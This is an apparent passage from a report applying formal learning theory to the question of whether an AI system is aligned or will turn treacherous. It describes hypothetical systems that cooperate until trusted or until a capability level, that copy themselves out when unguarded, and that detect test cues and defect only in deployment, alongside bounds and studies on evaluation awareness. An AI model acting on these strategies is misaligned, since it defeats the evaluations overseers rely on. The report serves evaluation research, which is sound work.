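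Running ahead with a small probability adds correspondingly fewer expected retractions in the worst case, but it still adds some. If an evaluator answers "one" on a clean record with probability 0.3, the adversary can force nearly 0.3 extra expected retractions in every class.

Tossing a coin to decide whether to answer is worse. Suppose that at each of the first 20 levels an evaluator answers "aligned" if the coin lands heads and "no opinion yet" if it lands tails, and that from level 21 on she always answers "aligned" as long as the record is clean. She retracts whenever tails follows heads, which has a one in four chance of happening at each toss after the first, so she can expect 4.75 retractions on an aligned system. An evaluator who answered "aligned" throughout would have none.

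These results concern randomness in the method, but tests of real AI systems also produce random data. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson only outline how the theorem might be extended to that case. They expect the simplest problems to be manageable. However, any statistical method that converges to the truth will sometimes mix simple and complex answers, so it can follow Ockham's razor only approximately.

### Simplicity and description length

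Many people use "simple" to mean "short to describe". In algorithmic information theory, the complexity of a sequence is roughly the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland favor a bias toward short programs, which is a version of this idea.

The two notions can give different results even for small numbers. The LessWrong post *Kevin T. Kelly’s Ockham Efficiency Theorem* writes numbers using only ones, plus and multiplication signs, and brackets. In this notation 12 has a shorter expression than 11, because 12 is three times four. If we measured the complexity of a treacherous hypothesis by the length of its critical level in this notation, T(12) would be simpler than T(11). In Kelly's sense they are equally complex, since each has one switch.

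The post explains Kelly's notion of simplicity in terms of camouflage. A universe with 256 kinds of particle can look for a while like one with 254, but a universe with 254 can't look like one with 256 because it has no more kinds to find. A is simpler than T in the same sense, because a treacherous system can look aligned for a while, which is also why treachery is hard to detect.

Kelly has two objections to using program length as a guide to the truth. First, the length of a program depends on the machine that interprets it. One machine may read the string "0" as a trivial function and a string of a million digits as a very complicated one, while another may do the reverse. The usual reply is that one machine can simulate the other, so their measurements differ by at most a constant. Kelly answers that the constant can be arbitrarily large, so changing machines can reverse any particular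 ranking. Second, program length depends on how the laboratory codes its data. If it records "grue" and "bleen" instead of "green" and "blue", a different sequence becomes the uniform one. Renaming the colors changes neither Kelly's own measure nor Schulte's results.

Some people worry that training favors schemers because their goals are simple. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming AIs discusses this argument, which uses a notion of simplicity closer to description length than to Kelly's. A schemer's goal might take one line to state, while a full description of what its developers want could be very long. But in Kelly's sense the schemer is more complex than the aligned system, because only the schemer's behavior includes a switch.

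Kelly's theorem neither supports nor undermines this worry, because it is about which conjectures an inquirer should make from a record, not which systems training is likely to produce. If someone showed that nine out of ten training runs end in a schemer, T would become much more probable, but the theorem would still allow only "aligned" or "no opinion yet" on a clean record.

Kelly's objections to program length may also be weaker here than in physics. He finds it hard to see what coding conventions could have to do with particles and galaxies. But a neural network is itself a computational object, and its architecture and training procedure may well make some goals easier to encode than others, though whether they do is an empirical question.

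### What Kelly does not claim

Kelly says that his argument doesn't imply that the simplest theory compatible with experience is true. Showing that it is true would require either a circular argument or what he calls "occult channels" between simplicity and the world. The truth may depend on effects that nobody can detect yet, in which case an inquirer who follows Ockham's razor is wrong now and will have to retract later, like everyone else.

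The argument also doesn't show that the simple answer is probable. Kelly shows this with a calculation about expected retractions, which can be applied to two evaluators who have to say whether a system is aligned. The first follows the natural rule. The second answers "not aligned" until she has seen ten clean levels, then switches to "aligned" and goes back to "not aligned" if a defection appears later. The system never turns with probability *a*, turns by level 10 with probability *b*, and turns after that with probability *c*.

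The first evaluator retracts once whenever the system turns, so she can expect *b* + *c* retractions. The second retracts once if the system never turns and twice if it turns after level 10, so she can expect *a* + 2*c*. The first can expect fewer retractions only if *b* is less than one half. If *a*, *b* and *c* are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the first evaluator's natural rule leads to 0.7 expected retractions and the second's suspicious rule to 0.5.

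If the suspicious evaluator waits longer than ten levels, *c* gets smaller and *b* approaches the total probability of treachery. The natural rule therefore beats every rule of this kind only if the probability that the system is aligned is at least one half. Kelly concludes that a Bayesian who wants to justify the razor this way has to assume in advance that the simple answer is probable, and that otherwise the calculation favors violating the razor.

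So if an evaluator already thinks that most systems like this one will turn early, Kelly's theorem gives her no reason to change her mind. Kelly compares methods by their worst case in each class, while she compares them by their average over the systems she expects to meet. Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham’s Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, objects that Kelly's argument therefore does not justify using simple theories in practical prediction.

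### Are the definitions made to fit the theorem?

A commenter on the LessWrong post complains that the rules of the game, together with an adversarial nature, seem designed to make this version of Ockham's razor the best strategy. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, a friend of Kelly's, has a milder worry. In his notes *Occam's Razor* (2016), he calls Kelly's nearly the only work he knows that justifies the razor without begging the question, changing the subject or making massive assumptions about the world. But he finds the theorems' definitions of "complexity" and "faster" less than compelling so far, though he thinks these problems can be solved.

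The suspicion is strongest about Kelly's general definition of complexity, which he needs for problems where the data don't arrive as a neat list of effects. The definition starts from the sequences of answers that nature can force every reliable method to give, and an answer is more complex the later it comes in such sequences. If complexity is defined by forced changes of answer, it is hardly surprising that following the order of complexity minimizes retractions.

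Kelly can reply that the definition can be tested independently of the theorem. When he applies it to polynomial laws, causal networks and conservation laws in physics, it picks out the same effects that intuition does. The LessWrong post's author makes a related point in the discussion, that Kelly is trying to explain, without assuming that simple theories are more probable, in what sense the razor works.

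Assuming an adversary is less artificial for AI systems than for particles, because a scheming system would also wait until the evaluator trusted it before revealing an effect. After that, it would seek power, whereas the adversary would try to force another retraction. But it could exploit any reliable evaluator by waiting, including one who follows the razor.

I find the objection more convincing when it concerns the choice of effects. Suppose a system has cooperated at odd levels and defected at even ones for 20 levels. It has switched 19 times, so if we ask how many times it will switch in total, the Ockham answer is 19. That answer implies that the system will defect at every level from now on, but most people would expect it to cooperate at level 21.

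The LessWrong discussion contains a similar case, a device that has emitted a particle every ten seconds for a million seconds. The post's author suggests asking instead whether it will always do so. "Always" is then the simpler answer, because a device that will eventually stop can look for a while like one that never will. The same change works for the AI system if the evaluator drops the assumption that the system will switch only finitely often and asks whether it always alternates.

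Kelly sees it as an advantage that simplicity depends on the question, because scientists routinely treat whichever exact hypothesis they are testing as the default until the data refute it. But the theorem doesn't tell the evaluator which question to ask, and she may not notice that the question about switches is the wrong one until she has seen the pattern.

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson call their own definition of simplicity very narrow. It allows for background knowledge about which sets of effects can occur, but not about their timing or order. An AI evaluator is most likely to have knowledge about timing, for example that a system is too weak to gain anything by turning before level 10, or would have no reason to wait past level 30.

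## How the choice of rival hypotheses changes the verdict

What an evaluator knows about timing determines which histories she considers possible. Formal learning theory can give her different advice for different sets of possible histories, but its advice does not depend on the words she uses to describe them.

### The same advice in another vocabulary

Schulte's results carried over from green and blue to C and D because changing the letters did not change the logical relations between records and hypotheses. Any acceptable translation preserves these relations, so an inquirer who translates her whole problem into another language gets the same advice in that language.

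Suppose the evaluator has a colleague who writes X and Y instead of C and D. Up to level 9, his X means cooperation and his Y means defection, and from level 10 on the meanings are swapped. He writes T(10) as XXXX..., which looks uniform, and A as nine Xs followed by Ys forever, which looks like a change of behavior.

Suppose he considers the same hypotheses as the evaluator, A and every T(*k*). An X at level 10 would prove T(10), and a Y would refute it. After a Y, T(11), T(12) and so on are still possible, and he writes each of these as nine Xs, some Ys and then Xs forever. However many Ys he sees, an X may come next. So A, which he writes as nine Xs and then Ys forever, is the only hypothesis on his list that no record can prove. By the argument from speed and retractions, he should therefore conjecture A from the start and not switch to T(10) after nine Xs.

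This may look like a trick, because either pair of words can be defined in terms of the other. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, points out that Goodman's argument depends on the perfect symmetry of these definitions, since any evidence for the ordinary continuation must then favor the grue one equally. Schulte finds the asymmetry in the list of hypotheses instead. The list contains a switch from C to D at every level, so A always has a remaining rival, whereas T(10) has no remaining rivals once the system has defected at level 10.

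### Chart's riddle

The colleague could also draw up a list of his own. Goodman's recipe is to take a uniform generalization and add rivals that switch at a critical time. In the colleague's letters the uniform generalization is XXXX..., and for each level *s* from 10 on he adds a rival with Xs before level *s* and Ys from then on. In Cs and Ds, his list looks like this:

- XXXX... is T(10), on which the system turns at level 10 and never goes back.
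- The rival that switches at level 10 is A.
- The rival that switches at level 15 is a system that cooperates through level 9, defects from level 10 to level 14, and cooperates again from level 15 on. Call this recovery hypothesis R(15), and define R(*s*) in the same way for every other *s* after 10.

The roles of A and T(10) are now reversed. A C at level 10 proves A, but no record can prove T(10), because a system that has defected so far may recover at the next level.

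In a 2000 commentary, the philosopher David Chart used hypotheses of this kind against Schulte by constructing a riddle in which the optimal conjecture on a sample of green emeralds is that all emeralds are grue. In *What To Believe and What To Take Seriously*, Schulte accepts the construction as rigorous and correct, and calls its predicates "gruegr", for emeralds that are green up to some point, then blue for a while, then green for good.

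The colleague's list of A, T(10) and every R(*s*) is enough to produce Chart's result. Suppose an evaluator starts with A. If the system defects at level 10, she retracts. If it goes on defecting, she must eventually settle on T(10), or her method won't be reliable. If a C comes after that, she must retract a second time.

Suppose she starts with T(10). If the system cooperates at level 10, she switches to A, which is then certain. If it defects, she keeps T(10) until a C appears at some level *s*, when she switches to R(*s*), which is also certain. Either way she retracts at most once. She could also limit herself to one retraction by offering no opinion before level 10, but then she would not be data-minimal. If she wants both speed and the fewest retractions in the worst case, she has to predict, while the record is still clean, that the system will turn at level 10.

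Schulte has a general test that confirms this count. A reliable method that first conjectures a hypothesis H risks at least two retractions if there is a possible stream on which H is false and no finite record ever entails the true hypothesis. (Schulte then calls the background knowledge a "1-feather" for H, after the shape of the diagram.) There is such a stream for A, the one on which T(10) is true, but there is none for T(10), because level 10 proves A if A is true, and level *s* proves R(*s*) if R(*s*) is true.

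The elimination ranks give the same result. T(10) is the simplest hypothesis because it has rank 1, while A and every R(*s*) are verifiable and have rank 0. Counting switches would still make A the simplest, since it has none. But Kelly's theorem assumes that an effect may take any length of time to appear, and that assumption fails here because the first defection comes at level 10 or not at all.

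This list could arise in practice. Suppose that level 10 is the first at which a system works without supervision, that the evaluator is sure the system would turn treacherous at that level or not at all, and that the developers will retrain it after any defection. Retraining might succeed soon, late or never, so every R(*s*) is possible.

### What tips the balance

The table shows how many retractions the best methods that always offer a conjecture make in the worst case, depending on their first conjecture. The figures follow from Schulte's definitions.

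| Levels at which the system may turn | May it later recover for good? | Starting with A | Starting with T(10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 10 only | No | 1 | 1 |
| Level 10 only | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Level 10 or level 15 | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Any level | No | 1 | 2 |
| Any level | Yes | 2 | 3 |

T(10) is the better conjecture only in the second row. Chart's result therefore requires a single critical level that the evaluator knows. If one more level is possible, the two conjectures tie, and if the system might turn at any level, A is again the better conjecture.

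The first two rows still pose a problem for using retractions to judge whether to trust a system. They differ only in what the system might do after it has turned. Whether it could stop defecting at level 40 has no bearing on whether it will start at level 10, yet it determines which prediction the evaluator should make at level 3. The possibility of recovery isn't evidence of treachery, so a count of retractions can't measure evidence.

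The problem disappears if she only has to say whether the system is aligned. The answer is then "not aligned" under T(10) and every R(*s*), so a recovery doesn't require her to change it. On Chart's list, either answer risks one retraction. Only the levels at which the first defection may come matter for this question. If it may come at any level, "aligned" is again the better conjecture.

### Selecting a hypothesis and taking it seriously

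Chart concluded that Schulte's approach does not resolve Goodman's problem, and suggested asking about the set of alternatives within which someone considers a hypothesis. Schulte replied that whether his approach resolves the problem depends on what Goodman's problem is.

Traditional confirmation theorists look for a relation between a hypothesis and the evidence. Schulte's relation also includes the alternatives, so that hypothesis *h* is an optimal inference from evidence *e* given a set H of alternatives. He thinks a question about *h* and *e* alone is incomplete, because it leaves out the alternatives and the inquirer's background knowledge and aims. If the problem is to find the right inference for a given set of alternatives and given evidence, his analysis solves it for both Chart's riddle and his own. He thinks Chart's example even proves that the analysis has no bias toward green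 and blue. The colleague with his Xs and Ys makes the same point, since Chart's list is Goodman's recipe carried out in the other vocabulary.

Schulte says that his theory does not address the separate question of which hypotheses deserve a place in the set. He chose "green" and the grue predicates because they appear in Goodman's writings, not because he thought them simpler or more worth testing. Philosophers have approached that question in several ways. Gilbert Harman called it the problem of which hypotheses to take seriously. Popper wanted a criterion to separate hypotheses worth testing from the rest, Carl Hempel asked what gives a claim "cognitive significance", and Kuhn held that a scientist's current paradigm limits what counts as an acceptable theory.

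Schulte adds that solving the second problem would not make his theory redundant. An inquirer should not adopt a hypothesis she had no reason to take seriously, but there will almost always be more than one serious candidate, and she still has to choose among them.

The reply successfully defends the theorems, but it leaves an AI evaluator without most of what they wanted from them. Suppose a developer and a critic both want to know which threshold, if any, a system has. The developer says that a turn could come at any level, so the efficient conjecture on his list is A. The critic says that only level 10 matters and that a turned system might recover, so the efficient conjecture on her list is T(10). Both are working from the same clean record, and both apply the theory correctly. They disagree about which histories are possible, and according to Schulte, they must settle that some other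 way.

### A riddle without a bound

For some lists of rival hypotheses, counting the worst-case number of retractions favors no conjecture. Schulte describes one such list, which he credits to Kelly and calls the Hypergrue Problem. If the first change of color occurs at stage *t*, at most *t* more changes can follow. Similarly, an AI system that first defected at level 6 could switch up to six more times, and one that first defected at level 100 up to a hundred more. Something like this might hold if the abilities that let a system wait also let it stop and resume defecting at will.

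The evaluator can use a reliable method in which she conjectures A until the first defection and then, after each switch, conjectures that it was the last. Once the first defection occurs, she knows how many switches can still come. If it occurs at level *t*, she retracts at most *t* + 1 times.

But nobody can name a maximum number of retractions in advance. Suppose someone claims that a reliable method never retracts more than *n* times. If the system cooperates for *n* + 1 levels, any later turn leaves room for more than *n* further switches, which an adversary can use to force more than *n* retractions. Each additional level of good behavior therefore raises the number of retractions that may still lie ahead.

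No reliable method has a finite bound on its retractions here, so minimizing worst-case retractions excludes none of them. Kelly's class-by-class comparison of methods still favors A on a clean record, because the adversary can delay the first switch until enough later ones are allowed. Schulte also mentions a finer measure from computer science that uses infinite ordinal numbers. Roughly, it lets an inquirer wait until some event, such as the first defection, before naming her maximum number of retractions.

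### Testability

The philosopher of science Daniel Steel approached Goodman's riddle from statistical learning theory, which people often associate with Occam's razor (Sterkenburg 2023, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*). The theory measures the simplicity of a set of hypotheses by its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the largest number of observations for which, whatever the results, the set contains a hypothesis that fits them. A set with a low VC dimension is easier to refute, so the measure resembles Popper's degrees of testability. The theory also connects VC dimension to expected prediction error.

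A on its own has dimension zero because it never allows a D. The T(*k*) taken together have dimension one. At level 5, for example, T(3) fits a D and T(9) fits a C. The dimension is no higher because, for any two levels, no T(*k*) fits a D at the earlier level and a C at the later one.

Steel argued in 2009 that statistical learning theory, which aims at accurate prediction, and formal learning theory, which aims at efficient convergence, give exactly the same result for a class of problems that includes Goodman's riddle. The two theories thus support each other, but the result still depends on which rival hypotheses are listed. On Chart's list, T(10) has dimension zero, as any single hypothesis does, while its rivals, A and the R(*s*), together have dimension one. Someone who compares T(10) with all those rivals together can therefore call T(10) more testable.

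### Induction as a norm

In 2010 Steel used formal learning theory to answer Hume directly. *Sur le problème de l'induction* (Kaiser 2018) reconstructs his argument. Hume's dilemma concerns the principle of induction, on which every inductive argument relies. If the principle is a truth of logic, denying it should be a contradiction, but it isn't. If it is a matter of fact, only an inductive argument could justify it, which would be circular.

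Steel proposed that the principle is a norm, meaning advice about how to reach a goal. Such advice often relies on experience, but it doesn't have to. If 13 people want to divide $611 equally, they can work out by arithmetic alone that each should take $47. Steel wanted to justify induction in the same way, by proving that it is the means to an epistemic goal.

His version of the principle has two clauses. For every universal generalization under consideration:

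1. There is some number *n* such that one adopts the generalization after at least *n* positive instances and no negative ones.
2. One rejects the generalization if a counterexample appears.

He applied this to *simple enumerative induction*, where the only hypotheses are a universal generalization and its negation, and claimed that a rule is logically reliable there if and only if it follows the principle. The proof runs along the same lines as the comparison of the bold and skeptical ornithologists, and adds that a rule also fails if it keeps the generalization forever after a counterexample. (A rule that takes a few stages to react to a counterexample also converges, so the second clause can only require rejection sooner or later.)

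Like Schulte's theorems, Steel's principle doesn't tell the evaluator how many clean levels she should wait for before she calls a system aligned.

### Is the truth on the list?

In *No answer to Hume* (2011), Colin Howson, another philosopher of science, called Steel's attempt fallacious and held that formal learning theory cannot in principle meet Hume's challenge. Kaiser attributes two objections to him.

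In one objection to Steel, Howson takes Goodman's riddle and removes "all emeralds are green" from the list of hypotheses. An inquirer can still follow the principle of induction for the remaining grue hypotheses, but if all emeralds are green, she will never find the truth because it isn't on her list. Howson concluded that following the principle is not enough for reliability. He also objected that Steel begs the question if he stipulates that the true hypothesis is on the list.

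Steel replied that his proof was only about simple enumerative induction. The set of hypotheses is part of what defines an inductive problem, so Howson had changed the problem. By Steel's definition, the inquirer in Howson's example even counts as reliable, since a rule has to converge only where some hypothesis on the list is true. Steel thought Howson was really worried about hypotheses that nobody has conceived of, which is a different problem from Hume's.

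Steel also used the example to argue that an inquirer who adds hypotheses in response to the data must still follow the principle of induction. If the truth is missing from the initial list, she is clearly better off than an inquirer who sticks to that list. But in Steel's view she still applies the principle at a higher level, to the hypothesis that the truth is on her current list.

Kaiser finds this reply evasive and proposes that an inquirer's list of hypotheses consist of a generalization and its negation, much as biologists test a null hypothesis against an alternative that covers everything else. The law of excluded middle then guarantees that one of the two is true.

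This works for A. If her hypotheses are "the system never defects" and "the system defects at some level", the evaluator has a reliable method even when she allows every sequence of Cs and Ds. But a complete list of hypotheses isn't enough in general. "The system defects finitely often" and "the system defects infinitely often" also cover every possibility, and no method can decide between them in the limit. The negation, "the system defects at some level", is also too broad for someone who has to prepare for a turn, because it covers everything from a turn at the next level to one isolated lapse at level 1,000.

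Steel's defense is good enough against Hume's dilemma because the dilemma threatened every inductive argument, so a single justified case answers it. The evaluator can't use this defense because she has to predict how a particular system will behave. If that system does something she left off her list, having solved the problem as she defined it won't help her.

### Choosing rivals for an AI system

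Schulte ends his reply to Chart by asking what should constrain the list of rival hypotheses, and mentions simplicity, testworthiness, aesthetic appeal and historical context. AI developers also know a good deal about how they trained the system, and can use that knowledge to constrain the list. Neither Schulte nor Steel discusses this, so the application that follows is this report's own.

Knowledge of training can easily justify adding a hypothesis. If the developers plan to retrain a system after any defection, the list should include hypotheses in which the system recovers. If level 10 is the first version they trained to pursue long tasks unsupervised, T(10) deserves attention. If some of the training data came from sources that nobody checked, someone may have planted examples that make the system turn under conditions they chose, much as the TrojAI team did with its small agents.

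Removing a hypothesis is harder. Chart's list requires the evaluator to exclude every level but one, and a reason to worry about level 10 is not a reason to stop worrying about level 11. If each new level comes from further training, the training that produces level 12 might also cause a turn at that level, and even a complete understanding of the first eleven levels would not rule this out. A claim such as "systems trained in this way do not wait for an opportunity" is itself a generalization, presumably from earlier systems, so Goodman's problem applies to it too.

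Wrongly including a hypothesis and wrongly excluding one also have different consequences. A method that is reliable for a set of possible streams is reliable for every subset of it, so an evaluator who includes an unnecessary hypothesis can still reach the truth. She may lose a deadline or a bound on retractions, and if she includes too much, the question may become unanswerable. But suppose she wrongly excludes every turn after level 30. When the system cooperates at level 30, she regards A as proved. If the system then turns at level 50, she will have been certain of a false conclusion for twenty levels, with no reason to keep watching. She should therefore demand stronger grounds for removing a hypothesis than for adding one.

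The evaluator can't count on the record to correct an omission in time. Steel's better inquirer adds hypotheses when the data require them, as a record such as CDC does, because it contradicts A and every T(*k*). But a clean record fits A at every level, so an evaluator with A on her list never needs another hypothesis to account for what she has seen, however many dangerous ones she has left out.

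## When aligned and treacherous systems leave the same record

If an evaluator leaves T(50) off her list of rivals to the aligned hypothesis, she finds out at level 50, when the system defects. She would never discover some other omissions. Suppose a system would copy itself out of its developers' control if it ever found an unguarded connection to the internet, and the developers never leave one unguarded. It cooperates at every level, so it produces the same data stream, CCCC..., as a system that would leave the connection alone.

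Two hypotheses are *observationally equivalent* if they predict the same observations, so even an infinite record cannot separate them. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, distinguish this problem from ordinary induction. In induction, a finite record leaves many candidates open, but a learner may still reach the right one in the limit, as when choosing between A and the T(*k*). In what they call indistinguishability, information was lost before the data reached the learner, and more data cannot recover it. This is the problem of telling a system with good goals from one with bad goals that never gets the chance to act on them.

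### Goals and behavior

In formal learning theory, a hypothesis is correct or incorrect for a given data stream. Hypothesis A meets this condition, but "the system has good goals" does not, because a system with good goals and a system with bad goals can both produce the all-C stream.

No method can reliably answer the question about goals if both kinds of system may produce this stream. A method's conjectures depend only on the record. The two systems produce the same record at every level, so the method makes the same conjectures about both and is wrong about at least one. This failure is simpler than the one for the question of whether a system defects finitely or infinitely many times, which required an adversary because the hypotheses predicted different data.

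An evaluator who treats A as a claim about goals therefore also assumes that every system with bad goals eventually gets a chance to defect and takes it, and that a system with good goals never produces a D. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) rejects both inferences when they start from outcomes. A misaligned system may never cause harm, and an aligned one may cause harm by accident or through effects outside the model. Großmann compares this to negligence law, which judges an action by what people could have known at the time. If developers decide what they intended only after seeing the result, they can call almost any harm "unintended", so he wants them to set the target in advance.

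A system's goals matter even if it has never behaved badly, because developers usually want the evaluator's verdict in order to decide whether to relax their controls. Relaxing them would give the system chances it has not had before, and a claim about its goals is partly a claim about what it would do with those chances. If the developers never changed anything, bad goals that never led to bad behavior could reasonably be ignored.

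### A precedent from psychology

Cognitive neuropsychologists have a similar problem when they study the human mind. Some think it consists of fairly independent modules that pass information to one another. For example, one module might analyze the sound of a word and send the result to a mental dictionary. Researchers try to find out which modules exist and how they connect by comparing how healthy people and people with brain damage respond to stimuli.

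According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Clark Glymour asked in 1994 whether any method was guaranteed to find the true architecture, given exhaustive evidence of this kind. He argued that none was, because no amount of stimulus and response data could distinguish some possible architectures from one another. He also explored how much it would help to have richer evidence, such as a *double dissociation*, in which one patient understands spoken but not written words and another understands written but not spoken words.

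Jeffrey Bub showed in the same year that, under restrictive assumptions about how modules connect, a complete set of behavioral observations is enough to identify the modular structure of a normal mind. His method represents each possible structure as a graph, with an arrow from each module to every module it uses. One graph is more constrained than another if the paths it allows are a proper subset of the other's. The researcher conjectures a graph that is as constrained as possible.

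An AI evaluator can likewise look for assumptions that exclude the troublesome rivals, or for another kind of evidence. Unlike the psychologists, who have to wait for patients with the right injuries, she can disable parts of an artificial network on purpose and see what the rest does.

### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, works out the problem for AI tests in the language of statistics. The main definitions are these:

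- An *evaluation regime* E is a finite testing protocol. Only finitely many *interaction histories*, which are sequences of inputs and responses, can occur under it.
- An *alignment hypothesis* describes how the system behaves in every possible history. It gives the probability of each response, given the history so far and any other information the system has.
- A system is *evaluation-aware* if its behavior depends on a signal that carries some information about the evaluation regime. The signal may be unreliable, and the system need not understand what it means.
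- A hypothesis is *verifiable* under E if no other hypothesis gives the same probabilities to all the data that E can produce.

Santos-Grueiro's notion of verifiability differs from the learning theorists'. If the evaluator could observe every capability level, A would be verifiable in Santos-Grueiro's sense, because A predicts C at every level and no T(*k*) does. It still wouldn't be verifiable in the learning theorists' sense, because no finite record entails it. If E covers only levels 1 to 20, A is unverifiable in both senses, since T(21) predicts the same twenty Cs.

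Theorem 1 has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes behavior only in a finite set of histories.
2. Some of the possible systems can react to signs of evaluation.
3. Two different hypotheses agree on all the histories in the tests and disagree on some others.

The theorem shows that no behavioral test with this regime can tell those two hypotheses apart. To prove it, Santos-Grueiro writes the probability of a test history as the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's inputs and of the system's responses, averaged over the signals that the system might receive during a test. The two hypotheses agree on every response probability, so they give every test history the same probability. Any score or summary of the tests then has the same distribution under both, and no rule for interpreting the results does better than guessing.

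The proof is correct, but it depends almost entirely on the third assumption, which already supplies the matching pair. It doesn't use the second assumption. With tests at levels 1 to 20, A and T(21) are such a pair, and a system for which T(21) is true may know nothing about tests. It may simply become strong enough at level 21. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that such pairs exist because evaluation is finite. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) has a similar theorem that doesn't involve evaluation awareness. It states that for any finite set of audit tests, some policy passes every test but is catastrophically unsafe on an untested input.

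The third assumption is also narrower than the proof requires. It covers systems that misbehave in histories outside the tests, but a system might receive exactly the same request in a test and in deployment and respond differently because some other sign distinguishes the two. The proof covers this case too, because it compares the two hypotheses only for signals that can occur during a test.

### When the tests keep growing

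Evaluation awareness matters once the evaluator can keep adding tests. Suppose the system's capabilities stay fixed, and she numbers all the situations it could face, then tests them one by one. Each entry in her record now stands for a test instead of a capability level. She wants to distinguish an aligned system from one that would defect in some of these situations in deployment.

If nothing marks the tests, the system does in each test what it would do in deployment. If it is treacherous, a test will eventually present a situation in which it defects, and the evaluator will see a D. Conjecturing "aligned" until then is therefore a reliable method. But if a sign marks every test, a system that defects only when the sign is absent will produce a C in every test.

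In an intermediate case, the sign is missing from one test in a thousand, at random, and the system always defects when it is missing. The evaluator then has a 63 percent chance of seeing a defection within 1,000 tests and a 95 percent chance within 3,000. Leaving the sign out of some tests would not expose a more cautious system that waited for positive evidence of deployment that the evaluator can't imitate, such as months of real correspondence with customers.

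| What the system can notice | When it defects | What an endless series of tests shows |
|---|---|---|
| No difference between tests and deployment | In certain situations | A D when such a situation comes up |
| A sign on every test | When the sign is absent | Only Cs |
| A sign on 999 tests in 1,000 | When the sign is absent | A D sooner or later, with probability 1 |
| A mark of deployment that no test carries | When it sees the mark | Only Cs |

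Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with simulated agents that have to cross a bridge over lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in tests but are present only half the time in deployment. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails. In 100,000 simulated episodes per condition, the careful agent failed in 0.009 percent of tests and the shortcut-taker in 0.008 percent. In deployment, the careful agent failed in 0.024 percent of episodes and the shortcut-taker in 48.381 percent. The simulation shows how little a large number of tests can reveal when they all contain a cue that is often missing in deployment. It isn't a discovery about AI, because Santos-Grueiro built the difference into the agents.

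A third agent in the example fails without the guardrails because it needs them to find its way, not because it is trying to save steps. An evaluator who saw only how often each agent failed, with and without guardrails, might be unable to tell it from the shortcut-taker. Even a record of misbehavior in deployment may therefore not be enough to determine a system's goals.

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to give one harmless answer when its instructions indicated an evaluation and another when they indicated deployment. This shows that ordinary training can produce this kind of conditional behavior.

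### How much a faint sign allows

Real tests may carry only a faint sign, and Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how differently a system can then behave in tests and in deployment. The limit uses *mutual information*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let I be the mutual information between the setting (test or deployment, each with probability one half) and everything the system observes. The argument has three steps:

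1. The setting influences the system's action only through what the system observes. The action therefore can't carry more information about the setting than the observations do.
2. When both settings are equally likely, the information that the action carries is equal to a standard measure of how far its probabilities differ between them, the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
3. This divergence is at least V²/2. Here V is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any type of action.

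Together these steps give V ≤ √(2I). The paper doesn't state a unit for I, but the inequality holds when I is measured in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. If I is 0.02, V is at most 0.2, so a system that defected in 1 percent of tests could defect in at most 21 percent of deployment cases.

An I of 0.02 is roughly what the system gets from a sign that lets it guess the setting correctly 60 percent of the time. If it defects whenever the sign points to deployment, it defects in 60 percent of deployment cases and 40 percent of tests. The difference of 0.2 is almost the maximum the bound allows, but an evaluator would be very unlikely to overlook a system that failed 40 percent of her tests.

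A system that never defects in tests can't defect as often in deployment. For the same I of 0.02, the inequality from the first step implies that it can defect in at most a little under 6 percent of deployment cases. It can come close to that limit by defecting whenever it sees a mark that never appears in tests but appears in about one deployment case in eighteen, even though such a mark carries very little information on average.

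The bound is therefore more useful for limiting the rate of ordinary failures than for ruling out a catastrophe, which would require I to be exactly zero. A mark that appears in one deployment case in a million carries less than a millionth of a nat of information. But a system that handles ten million cases will see the mark ten times on average, and a single defection may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

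The bound also compares a system's behavior in tests with its behavior in deployment. If T(21) is true of a system, it may behave identically in both at level 20, making V zero, and still turn at level 21.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

An evaluator needs an upper limit on I to use the bound, but experiments on whether systems can recognize tests give her only a lower limit. Suppose a system correctly classifies 90 percent of an equal mixture of test and deployment transcripts. Then I is at least 0.37 nats, and the bound on V can't be lower than 0.86, which is almost no guarantee. If the system does no better than chance, she still can't conclude that I is small, because a more capable system might notice a sign that this one missed. Much like A, the claim that nothing marks these tests can be refuted by a single counterexample but not proved by a series of failures to find one.

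Großmann cites Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), who fine-tuned models on texts describing evaluation procedures and found that the models then refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. This suggests that evaluation awareness can make models look safer than they are. The study doesn't measure how aware other models are, and a higher refusal rate alone doesn't show that a model behaves worse elsewhere. Showing that would require comparing the model's responses to the same requests with and without signs of a test. Großmann also cites Kale and colleagues (2026), who found that monitoring becomes less reliable when agents know someone is observing them.

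These findings make it hard to assume that nothing distinguishes tests from deployment. An evaluator who wants to rely on that assumption should put some effort into making tests resemble deployment.

### A system that waits for the verdict

An evaluator's own verdict is the most awkward sign for her to remove. In the problems so far, the data stream didn't depend on her conjectures. The imaginary adversary only chose a stream on which a given method fails. But a real system could react to her conjectures. Let W be the hypothesis that the system cooperates until she declares it aligned, and defects at every level after that. Suppose she knows that either A or W is true.

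If she never declares the system aligned, she sees only Cs in either case, so she can't find out that W is true. She also never gives the right answer if the system is aligned.

If she declares it aligned after level *n*, a C at level *n* + 1 proves A and a D proves W. She retracts at most once. She also reaches certainty, which she can't do when the rivals are the T(*k*). But she can expose W only by declaring it aligned, which triggers the D.

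When the rivals are the T(*k*), waiting helps an evaluator avoid some errors, because each clean level refutes one of them. But clean levels before her declaration give her no information about W, and if the system is W, waiting until level 500 instead of level 5 means it is much more capable when it defects. An evaluator who mainly fears W therefore has a reason to declare early, while one who mainly fears a turn at some fixed level has a reason to wait, and one who fears both can't act on both reasons.

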